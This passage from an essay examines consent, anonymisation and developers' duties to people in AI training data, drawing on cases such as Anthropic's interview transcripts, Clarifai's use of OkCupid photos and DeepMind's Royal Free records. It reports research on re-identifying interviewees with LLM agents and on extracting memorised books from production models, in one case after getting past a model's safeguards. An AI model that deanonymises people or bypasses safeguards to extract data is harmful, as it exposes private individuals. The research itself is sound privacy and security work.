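Of the ChatGPT users in Tran's survey, 82 per cent called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47 per cent had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Sceptics say such behaviour shows how little people value privacy. Martin and Nissenbaum answer that people adjust what they disclose to the situation, so their answer to a vague survey question need not conflict with a particular disclosure. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* also rejects the inference that people who disclose information are indifferent to privacy. This seems right, because someone who asks a chatbot about a lump has not expressed an opinion on whether the conversation should be used for training.

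Still, objecting in a survey has no consequences, so surveys may overstate how many people would refuse a real request. In the biobank survey, 32 per cent were unwilling to give broad consent, but when researchers in Seattle and Detroit asked for real permission, only about one in nine of those who answered refused. The people they asked had volunteered for research before, so we can't assume that others would answer the same way.

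Narrators and archive donors have received much less attention. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2025) reports interviews with qualitative researchers, one of whom thought participants should know before an interview if AI will analyse it. That is a researcher's opinion, and it concerns analysis rather than training. The medical findings may not carry over to people who talked in order to be heard, but an archive could ask its living narrators. At the Detroit price, contacting two hundred of them would cost less than $10,000, and their answers would be a better guide to the 1988 tape than more surveys about blood.

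### Whether a majority can speak for the rest

Suppose a developer commissions a poll and 68 per cent of people approve of training on old records. A legislature could use the result to learn which rules people could live with, and a review board could use it to judge what a reasonable person might expect. On the waiver account of consent, however, it would not give anyone permission to use the material of the other 32 per cent. People seem to distinguish between supporting a project and agreeing to take part in it. Cote and colleagues cite a national survey in which 84 per cent supported a large genetic study but only 60 per cent would have taken part.

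Even when a majority consents, refusals can be more common in some groups than in others. In the biobank survey, 71 per cent of white respondents would give broad consent, against 49 per cent of Black respondents. A rule that followed the national majority would override the wishes of about half of a group with good historical reasons to distrust medical research. A state may sometimes override refusals, but elected politicians then have to defend the decision. A developer with a favourable poll has no such authority, and respecting refusals often means losing little, as when the Detroit team lost the data of 98 people.

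Majority opinion is more useful as evidence about people nobody can ask. If the 678 people the Detroit team could not find were like those who answered, about 600 would have agreed and 76 would have refused, but nobody could tell which were which. A committee might reasonably accept including people who would have refused if the records were for lung cancer research. A company that wanted the same records for a general chatbot would have a weaker reason to override the refusals, and there would probably be more of them, since the people who agreed in Detroit were agreeing to medical research.

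## Whether anonymising or deleting the material ends the obligation

A hospital or archive that can't find the people in its records may say it doesn't need to, because its staff have removed the names and the material is no longer about anyone in particular. It may add that anyone who objects can withdraw. Both arguments depend on techniques that researchers have tested hard since the end of 2025, with some discouraging results. Even if the techniques worked perfectly, tests couldn't settle whether using them would release the hospital or archive from what it promised.

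### The Anthropic interviews

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. A tool that runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, asked the questions in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. The participants were 1,000 people from a general range of jobs, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, mostly writing and visual art. Anthropic (2025) reported that it found them through crowdwork platforms, where people do small tasks for pay, and that all of them had given informed consent to research on their interviews and to public release of the transcripts. The company removed some identifying details before publishing.

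Participants heard something more comforting during the interview. The script for the general group included the line "rest assured that anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, quotes it in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), which describes her attempt to identify some of the scientists. Twenty-four of them had mentioned published work. Using widely available AI tools, she linked six of their interviews to particular publications, for less than 50 cents an attempt. A seventh match looked likely, but she didn't count it because the scientist's main project was probably still under review. When a paper has several authors, there is some doubt about which of them gave the interview, but some of the six matches were theses, which have only one author.

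The scientists still had something to lose, although they had not talked about illness or affairs. Some had admitted doubting their own technical skills or had criticised colleagues, and others had described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that it take the transcripts down at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic answered that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its cuts as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It amended the dataset's description to say clearly that the consent covered raw transcripts, and had taken no other action by 8 January 2026. In February a spokesperson repeated the point about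 consent in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), and said that the company follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

If participants knew that anyone could read their words, Anthropic did not need anonymity to justify publishing them. This reply is weaker for participants who agreed to publication on the understanding that they would be anonymous. On Dougherty's account of consent, what an interviewer says is evidence of what people agreed to, and here the interviewer was Anthropic's own software. Its assurance was literally true, since Anthropic attributed nothing to anybody, but a participant could easily have heard it as a promise that nobody would find out who they were. Li notes that the company has not disclosed the full consent process, so outsiders can't tell how prominent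 the advice to leave out identifying details was. That advice is also hard to follow when the interviewer opens by asking a scientist to describe a recent research project.

The terms have since changed. For sessions from 23 March 2026 onwards, Anthropic tells participants that it may publish their de-identified responses, in line with choices they make during the session. Under a supplementary privacy policy, Anthropic may also train models on the responses and share them with outside researchers or journalists. Almost no oral history form states its purpose as clearly, though Li's results cast doubt on how well de-identification protects participants. Researchers can also work with such material without it being published. In a pilot project on how people use Claude, Anthropic kept the raw conversations on its own servers, and the outside researchers never had access to them.

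### How many people a stranger could find

Other researchers soon tried to identify people from the same transcripts. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their system named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names correct, though only the participants could confirm this. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, went through all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that held up after several rounds of checking. These methods didn't identify most participants, but that may change. A scientist whose paper was unfinished in 2025 becomes easier to find once it is published, so a custodian can't assume that a transcript that passes one test will stay anonymous.

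Since nobody outside Anthropic knows the participants' true identities, Wen and Li also used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews, each based on a real person who had described themselves publicly online. The best AI systems named the right person in about 48 per cent of them. These people had put far more about themselves online than most of us do, so the figure doesn't show how often AI could identify the average interviewee. The test is more useful for comparing ways of hiding people's identities. In a sample of 143 transcripts where at least one system had named the right person, standard software that masks names, places and similar details left 85.3 per cent identifiable to at least one system. The average success rate fell only from 75 to 62 per cent. Deleting the phrases that gave people away reduced it to 35 per cent. Replacing true details with false ones had roughly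 the same effect, but would make a transcript useless to a historian.

The systems also made mistakes that could hurt bystanders. When they had found the right person but gave a different answer, they named another specific person about four times in five. Someone who never gave an interview could be named as the source of a stranger's remarks about a boss.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tried stronger anonymisation methods on 53 of Anthropic's real transcripts, chosen because the researchers could trace each one to a person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Three AI systems then tried to re-identify the speakers. To measure how useful the anonymised transcripts remained, the researchers checked how many of the connections between a participant's background and opinions a reader could still recover.

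| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that masks names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One AI rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| An earlier AI method that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| The researchers' own method, tailored to each transcript | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random replacement of words, at the strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

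Li and colleagues' own method is an improvement, and archives could run a version of it on their own computers. But it has no mathematical guarantee, and they warn that stronger systems may find people whom these three systems missed. It also loses about a quarter of the connections. Interviews are useful because of their particular details, and people recognise one another by those same details.

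All these studies measure whether a stranger can identify people using the web. The woman interviewed in 1988 has probably left little there, so a stranger might never find her, but her sister and many people in her town would recognise her from the interview. An archive that wants to anonymise it has to consider who might read it, as European regulators now do. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, explain that the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. If a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute, whether they are anonymous for the institute depends on whether the institute could identify the patients. A document on the open web has far more readers. In one case the EU's highest court took into account that investigative journalists, who have better research skills than most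 people, would read a press release. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 30 October.

### What people are owed when nobody can identify them

A ruling by the same court in September 2025 suggests that even perfect anonymising would not end every obligation. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. It argued that it didn't have to tell people about Deloitte if Deloitte couldn't identify them. According to the EDPB, the court disagreed because the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organisation collects it, and is part of the relationship between the organisation and those people. The agency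 knew who everyone was when it collected the comments, so whether Deloitte could identify them later made no difference.

The ruling requires telling people, but not getting their permission. Its reasoning extends naturally to promises, though. When a clinic tells a patient what her recording is for, it knows who she is, and she decides what to say based on what it tells her. Removing her name afterwards does not change what she was told. People in the American biobank survey seem to have felt similarly, since many objected to particular purposes even though a committee would protect their privacy.

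Anonymity protects groups even less. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that developers often design models trained on personal data to draw conclusions about other people. For example, a clinic serving a small immigrant community might strip the names from its therapy recordings, and a company might use them to train a model to predict from a person's speech whether they are depressed. An insurer could then run the model on new applicants, including the patients' relatives, without knowing any patient's name. If the model misclassified a local way of speaking as a symptom, the insurer would turn away healthy people. If the model was accurate, the insurer would learn something that applicants had chosen not to mention.

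European law would give an applicant some protection, because her score is information about her, but it would give the community no say over the training. The Havasupai donors had a similar complaint about the migration research, and their complaint did not depend on anyone being named in it. Not every generalisation about a group wrongs its members. For example, people from a certain region benefit when doctors know that a disease is common among them. The insurer's model is different because it leaves the group worse off, and the group had no part in the decision and would very likely have refused. Removing the names can make this worse, because nobody can then ask the patients or remove the recordings of those who object.

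### What a model keeps

Whether a person can withdraw from a finished model depends first on what the model has kept. Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. The chance of producing a passage is the product of the chances of producing each token in turn. A model that gave each of 50 tokens a probability of one half would produce the whole passage about once in a thousand trillion attempts. To produce it half the time, the model would need a probability of about 98.6 per cent for each token. Probabilities that high usually result from the passage appearing many times in the training data.

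Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that if a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models memorise more of their training data, and that longer prompts bring out more of what they memorised.

The share of a book that can be extracted from a model can vary widely between books and between models. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for 50-token passages that a model would reproduce at least half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, these covered 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. For an older Meta model of nearly the same size,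 the Harry Potter figure was 4.4 per cent, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, tested commercial models. They recovered 76.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all three.

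A transcript on one library page is much more like the obscure novel than Harry Potter. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted test passages in training data and found that memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the whole collection. Models could also forget a passage that appeared only early in training. So a general model trained on trillions of tokens, with the 1988 interview appearing once, will almost certainly be unable to reproduce it word for word.

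There are exceptions. Other sites may have copied the transcript, or a local newspaper may have quoted its best story, which could well be the one about the neighbour. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce personal details that had appeared in only one training document, although often several times within it. A surname can easily appear forty times in a life story. A model might also learn a fact without memorising the sentence that stated it, and tests for word-for-word copying would miss that.

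The more important exception concerns small models. An archive that trains a narrow model on its own ten thousand interviews may use each interview several times, and each makes up a far larger share of the training data than it would for a commercial chatbot. By the *Hubble* findings, the archive's model is therefore more likely to retain what the woman said about her illness. Lo's Protocol favours narrow models because the archive can shut them down. On memorisation alone, it should favour the commercial chatbot, unless the archive keeps its model in-house or tests it before letting anyone use it.

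Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the result, offers stronger protection. Google's researchers used it in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a small language model, and detected no memorisation in their tests. However, the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee also covers only one stretch of 1,024 tokens at a time. A two-hour interview would fill about two dozen of these, so the guarantee is much weaker for the whole interview than for any few minutes of it.

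### Taking someone out of a finished model

The only method certain to work is to delete the interview and retrain the model from the beginning. Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, so doing this for one person would be unreasonable. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version, in which a developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only one of the ten models. However, small separate models learn less than one large one, and developers of large language models have not adopted this method.

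However, they replace their models every few months, and leaving the woman out of the next one takes almost no work if somebody has kept a list of what to leave out. This is the most realistic form of withdrawal from a commercial model, and few consent forms mention it. If a model's weights are public, it doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

Unlearning is meant to avoid the wait. Engineers train the finished model a little further to make it worse at the chosen material while keeping it good at everything else. If this worked, the model would behave as if it had never been trained on the interview. Recent tests suggest that it mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that the models kept 21 per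 cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that stores each weight less precisely so that a model can run on cheaper hardware.

Deeb and Roger had already found in 2024 that retraining such models on some of the removed facts restored 88 per cent of their accuracy on other removed facts that were not in the retraining data. Those facts must still have been in the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate the answers of one that had been through unlearning. The new model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as a model retrained from scratch. However, the method needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power of full retraining, so it is hardly practical for individual requests.

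These experiments used material that models knew well, such as famous books or facts about the world. But if the model couldn't repeat any of our narrator's interview before unlearning, a test has nothing to measure, and the developer can't show her that unlearning changed anything.

Output filters check each answer before the user sees it and block anything on a list, without changing the model's weights. They work immediately and can stop a chatbot from repeating a known passage or a telephone number. To run one, though, the developer has to keep a record of the words the person wanted removed. Filters also handle names badly. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. Anyone who runs a public model on their own machine can leave the filter out.

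How much this matters depends on what withdrawal is meant to achieve. In medicine it usually stops further use, and nobody expects researchers to withdraw a published result. A developer can argue that training is likewise finished. That seems fair if the interview barely changed the model's weights. But if the model can still recite what the interviewee said about her husband, every answer it gives about him is a new use of her interview, and she has good reason to want it stopped.

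### What regulators can order

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB whether a finished model can itself count as personal data, and the Board answered in its 2024 opinion that it sometimes can. A model is anonymous only if the chance is insignificant that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it, even accidentally, by querying the model. Regulators have to judge this case by case and cannot rely on the developer's word alone. Some models, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, can never qualify as anonymous.

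If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still holds personal data, regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate. Another company that takes over the model is expected to check where the data came from, and can't claim it didn't know if a court has already ruled against the developer. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that data protection law doesn't apply to running it, and that the unlawful training should not affect its later use. Regulators can still punish the training, but the developer would often keep the benefit of material it had no right to use, as long as nobody could be identified from the model. This would work against the woman of 1988, because a large model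 is unlikely to have memorised her.

*EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, reports that the Board has since adopted guidelines on both anonymisation and scraping, at the same meeting in July. The changes to the GDPR now under negotiation would go further by accepting filters where deletion isn't technically possible.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, took a different approach. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this approach to a 2019 settlement over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. The settlement required the deletion of any algorithms that came even partly from that data. In January 2021, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to destroy within ninety days any models it had developed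 with data collected illegally from its users.

In both settlements, the FTC looked at how the company had made the model, and the outcome did not depend on whether anyone could extract a photograph or a profile from it. European regulators look instead at what a model contains. The American approach is better suited to a broken promise, because a company that used people's photographs dishonestly has gained from them even if the model's weights retain no trace of them.

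It has a weaker legal footing, though. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often get more from a settlement than from a court order, and they expected it to keep seeking deletion until a court ruled that it lacked the authority. The agency seems to have become less inclined to seek deletion without any such ruling. In late March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it alleged had given another company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, without restricting their use. The recipient, Clarifai, used the photos to train facial recognition models. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, the settlement required neither a payment nor the deletion of any data. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that all options were still available but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the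 problem".

Some Democrats complained that the settlement was too weak. The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that in April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had deleted the models too. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that the transfer of the photos, which took place in 2014, had broken OkCupid's own privacy policy, and that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. A facial recognition model from those years would be worth very little now, which may have made it easier to give up, and deleting it could not undo any use made of it in the twelve years after the transfer.

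### Which promises survive

Whether anonymising material discharges a custodian's duty depends on what the custodian promised. A hospital that promised only to keep patients' identities secret has kept its word if nobody can work out who they are, though given Li's results it should check this with something better than software that masks names. A library that told a narrator her tape was for scholars and schools made a promise about how the tape would be used, and removing her name doesn't keep that promise, even if a developer might argue that the interview is then no longer really hers. A historian who reports that nine out of forty narrators mentioned a strike doesn't break it, because that is the kind of research the tape was for. A developer who trains a model on the whole text is using it for something else, and that use has already happened by the time anyone can show that the weights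 kept none of it.

Anonymising also does nothing for a narrator who wanted credit, and it can't make up for failing to tell people about a use they would have refused. Deletion does more to honour a promise about how material will be used, because it at least stops the use. But it works well only before training, which is one reason Lo treats training as something archives can't undo. Custodians who offer a right to withdraw should therefore say when that right ends. An archive could promise to take an interview down and leave it out of any later training, but make clear that models trained before then will not change.

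An organisation that lets people opt out should also be clear about what it will remove. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes recordings and texts for language research, describes a collection of recorded speech whose consent form let people opt out of future use of their audio. Of the 386 participants, 65 opted out. The published collection leaves out their recordings but includes their transcripts. This is consistent with the form, but someone who opted out because she didn't want strangers studying her conversation would be surprised to find her words still there.

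## What a developer owes people it never dealt with

The woman interviewed in 1988 dealt with a history project, which told her what the tape was for and then passed it to a library. A company that trains a model on the transcript decades later has promised her nothing and has probably never heard of her. Whether the earlier duties apply to that company may depend on how it got the material, for example by asking for it, receiving it under a contract or finding it on the web.

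### Four companies and the people in their data

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that checks test results and alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that the trust had broken data protection law. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data to test the app. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes that the regulator imposed no fine and let Streams keep using the data.

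The finding was against the hospital alone, because DeepMind counted as a data processor, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions. IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* reports that an independent review cleared DeepMind for the same reason. DeepMind was more critical of itself, admitting in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that its first agreement with the hospital lacked detail, that it should have publicised the work, and that it had thought about what clinicians wanted but too little about its accountability to patients. Streams was designed so that DeepMind could add AI later, so the case was about testing software rather than training a model.

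A patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million, complaining that the companies had used the records partly to develop their own products. The Court of Appeal's *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024) ended the claim. Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024), by a barrister from the chambers that represented Prismall, explains that both sides accepted that individual patients might win. But someone who sues for a whole group must show that everyone in it has the same interest, so the judges considered the weakest case they could imagine, a patient with a trivial record who had already talked about it in public. That patient had no realistic claim, so the action failed for everyone.

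Crisis Text Line, an American charity, trains volunteers to counsel people by text message. It let its founder start a for-profit company, Loris, and kept a significant share in it. The technology researcher danah boyd (2022), a founding board member of the charity, describes the plan in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. Loris would use the charity's experience to teach people at other companies how to handle difficult conversations, and would be given controlled access to messages with identifying details removed. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that by the time the arrangement became controversial, Loris was selling AI software that helped customer service agents judge a customer's mood. Loris advertised that the AI drew on "nearly 200 million messages".

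Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it within days. The charity said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data, which Loris had not accessed since the beginning of 2020. Its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the charity had required Loris to return or delete the data and had made no money from the relationship. Neither statement mentions the software Loris had built with the messages.

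In the OkCupid case, the developer, Clarifai, asked for the data. The Star quotes a 2014 email in which Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, told an OkCupid co-founder that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and sister companies. It could share with others if it first let users opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai belonged to none of those three groups, that OkCupid told users nothing, and that OkCupid later tried to conceal what it had done. The agency did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai has since deleted the photographs and the models.

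The most recent dispute began in November 2026, when a mother using the name Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The hospital uses Abridge, an AI tool that records conversations between clinicians and patients and drafts the notes. WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) quotes her complaint that nobody told the family the tool was "listening, capturing, and preserving every word". *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports her further allegation that recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products. Her two children's care included mental health services. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026)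 describes another suit, which alleges that health care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

### Passing on more permission than one has

The simplest argument that duties follow the material is that people generally can't pass on a right they don't have. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle, even in good faith, normally has to give it back, because the thief had no right to sell it. Similarly, a hospital that may use a patient's records only for her care can't give a software company permission to train a commercial product on them, even in a signed contract.

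This works only if the patient already had a claim against everybody and the hospital merely had a limited exception to it. That fairly describes medical records, but not the 1988 interview if the woman assigned her copyright to the library, because the library then owns the whole copyright. Only its promises limit what it may do with the interview, and promises usually bind only the people who make them. If a man promises his sister never to sell their mother's piano and then sells it, he has wronged his sister, but the buyer may play or resell it.

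English judges made an exception for land in *Tulk v Moxhay* in 1848. Tulk had sold the garden in Leicester Square, London, to a buyer who promised to keep it as a garden. A later owner, Moxhay, wanted to build there. He had made no such promise but knew about it when he bought the land. The court stopped him because it thought it unfair that the first buyer could escape the promise by selling to someone else, perhaps at a higher price. Courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to ordinary goods, since trade would be difficult if every buyer inherited every seller's promises. A transcript circulates as easily as goods do, but a library's promise about one tape is as specific as the promise about the garden. Moxhay's knowledge of the promise counted against him, and a developer that has read the release form also knows what was promised.

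### The law of confidence

The law of confidence also depends on what the recipient knows. It began by protecting secrets between people who trusted each other and now extends well beyond them. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), about *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. Lord Goff explained that a duty arises when someone receives confidential information with notice that it is confidential, in circumstances where it would be just to stop them disclosing it. Nobody can avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the obvious. Lord Goff's examples were an obviously confidential document that a fan blows out of a window into a crowded street, and a private diary that a passer-by picks up and must keep secret despite never having met the diarist.

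In a later case, an employee of the Prince of Wales passed his private journals to a newspaper group. According to i-law, the prince's solicitors told the group that someone had removed the journals in breach of trust, but the *Mail on Sunday* published extracts anyway and lost in court. A developer that receives therapy transcripts is in a similar position, even if no solicitor warns it. In 2020 a hacker put patients' notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, on the dark web. An engineer who found those notes in a training set would almost certainly know that the patients hadn't meant them for publication.

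Lord Goff also set three limits:

- The duty does not cover information that has become so generally accessible that nobody can still regard it as confidential.
- It does not cover useless information or trivia.
- A stronger public interest in disclosure can outweigh it.

The limit on accessible information excludes most of the woman's interview from the duty of confidence, since the library put it online. Lord Goff would have applied the limit even where someone published the secret without the right to do so. He compared such a person to a night watchman who burns down the building he guards, and who must pay for the damage but has nothing left to guard. So if the woman repeated something the neighbour had told her in confidence, she or the library might have wronged the neighbour, but a developer that later copied the page would probably not owe the neighbour a duty of confidence.

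English law is even less useful against a change of purpose. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled on a plan by a company, Source Informatics, to buy prescription data from pharmacists after they had removed the patients' names. The court held that the pharmacists would not breach confidence, because the patients' privacy was safe and the patients had no further right to control the information. Crisis Text Line could have relied on similar reasoning in England, provided its removal of names worked. But EPIC, an American privacy group, considered it unethical to use crisis messages for commercial research, however well they were anonymized.

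American courts recognise a narrower duty, mostly for doctors and other professionals, and only a few, including Ohio's, have extended it to outsiders. In *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999), a hospital had let a law firm search patient registration forms for people whose bills public benefits might cover. The state's supreme court held that patients could sue the hospital for unauthorised disclosure and an outsider for inducing it. A software vendor that persuaded an Ohio hospital to hand over recordings for training could in principle face the same claim.

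### Profiting from someone else's broken promise

Philosophers who write about complicity usually distinguish people who contribute to a wrong from those who only benefit from it afterwards. Clarifai is closer to the first group. If the allegations about OkCupid are right, OkCupid broke its promise to users because Clarifai asked for the photographs. Clarifai may not have known that the policy forbade the transfer, but it could have asked what users had agreed to before training on their faces. This moral judgement goes further than the FTC did, because the agency was enforcing a law against deceiving consumers and Clarifai had told OkCupid's users nothing.

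Loris is a harder case because people disagree about whether anyone broke a promise. Every texter received an automatic reply with a link to the terms, which allowed the sharing. boyd knew that nobody in a crisis would read them and wrote that terms of service are not consent, but voted for the arrangement in the hope that better-trained people elsewhere would reduce the need for a crisis line. Whether Loris was complicit depends on the earlier dispute about what people consented to. If the terms were enough for consent, Loris was complicit in nothing, but if what texters understood matters more, it can't plead ignorance, since its founder had also founded the charity.

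A developer that downloads an old dataset improperly released by a stranger may owe something to the people in it, even though it had no part in the release. A woman who learns that her late uncle paid for her house with a friend's stolen savings did nothing wrong, but most people would think she should not simply carry on as before. The comparison is imperfect, because the friend lost the savings, while a narrator in the dataset still has her story. But courts sometimes take away profits without requiring a matching loss. The House of Lords lifted the ban on reporting *Spycatcher* because the book was already available worldwide, but made the *Sunday Times* hand over its profits from the first extract, published before the book came out in the United States. Similarly, a developer could owe people a share of its gains even when deleting their material would no longer help them.

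Buying improperly released material also gives custodians a reason to release more of it. The effect is small when someone downloads a free dataset once, but considerable when a large company pays for collections without asking where they came from.

### Control over the final use

In 1932 the House of Lords heard the case of May Donoghue, who had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer that, she said, contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract with anyone. The judges held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care, partly because nobody between the factory and her glass could reasonably have inspected the contents. An AI developer is in a similar position to the manufacturer. Neither a library nor the people in its transcripts can see how a company has trained a model on them or what users ask it. The developer can test what the model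 reveals, refuse some customers, and keep the model out of uses such as setting insurance premiums.

This argument doesn't depend on a promise or on anything being shared in confidence, so it covers the neighbour as well as the woman, and public pages as well as private ones. The Loris case illustrates it. The charity's board approved training tools for people who wanted to handle conflict better, but Loris ended up selling software for customer service chats. Loris was the first to know that its business was changing. Perhaps the charity should have written a tighter contract, but no contract could have covered every possible change.

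The argument has two important limits. First, it justifies care about a model's effects but gives no reason to refuse material whose use affects nobody, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks the Havasupai donors would have been wronged even if they had never found out. Second, a developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, so it must take whatever care it owes before then.

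### Trust is personal

The developer's most appealing defense is that trust exists between particular people. On this view, the interviewer who sat in the narrator's kitchen for an afternoon could betray her because she trusted them, but a developer she never dealt with could not. Solow-Niederman's *Beyond the Privacy Torts* proposes that courts treat some companies as "data confidants" because modern transactions create relationships of trust. That proposal would suit OkCupid, which had users who read its promises, much better than a developer whose software copied a page from a library's website.

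A developer that never dealt with an oral history narrator still owes it to her to respect the limit on how others may use her material. Ignoring that limit can wrong her even if it doesn't betray her, just as a burglar who reads someone's diary does wrong without betraying anyone. Obligations of care, such as keeping in touch with her, stay with the interviewer and the archive. It would be odd to expect them of a company that holds one page about her among billions.

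### The custodian as gatekeeper

A developer can also argue that checking permission is the custodian's job. The hospital has the consent forms, knows its patients and can write to them. If every company working for a hospital had to check permission again, patients would get the same question from many companies, and each company would need to see identifiable records to ask it. The regulator divided responsibility this way in the Royal Free case, which is sensible when a company does only what the hospital tells it to.

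A company's claim that it was only following instructions is less convincing when it has its own plans for the data. Under current European law, a processor that decides for itself what to use personal data for counts as a controller, with a controller's responsibilities. A vendor that used a hospital's recordings to improve a product it sold to other hospitals would have trouble making that claim.

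Custodians can also have a financial interest in sharing data. OkCupid's executives had invested in Clarifai, and Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris and hoped it might one day help pay for the service. A developer that knows about such an interest has less reason to rely on the custodian's assurance. Web crawling bypasses the custodian altogether. Ard argues in *Confidentiality and the Problem of Third Parties* that laws often protect information by regulating whoever is likely to hold it, such as libraries for reading records, and that these laws fail when unexpected outsiders get hold of it.

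The Royal Free case shows that patients can be left without a remedy when only the custodian is responsible. The hospital paid no fine, DeepMind had broken no data protection rule, and the patients' joint claim failed. A hospital may be the right body to decide, but that helps patients only if someone is held accountable for a bad decision. The Dayton suit is also against the hospital, even though Abridge allegedly trained on the recordings.

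### Not knowing the history of a billion documents

A developer that collects a billion documents can't owe anyone a manual check of each document's history. At one minute per document, the checks would take an employee about 16.7 million hours, or more than 8,000 years of full-time work.

Developers can check documents by website or collection instead of one at a time. Reading a large archive's terms can take a few minutes and cover thousands of interviews. De Lima and Yang took their oral histories from only three institutions, so they could have asked each one what its narrators had agreed to. Software can also flag pages that look like therapy notes or court testimony for someone to examine. Lord Goff's standard is reasonable here because it denies an excuse only to people who avoid finding out, and doesn't require them to know or investigate everything. A developer that discards every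 document's web address before training adds to its own ignorance. Once someone shows it that a collection came from a breach of trust, it can no longer claim not to know, and should at least leave the material out of the next model.

### People whom participants named or described

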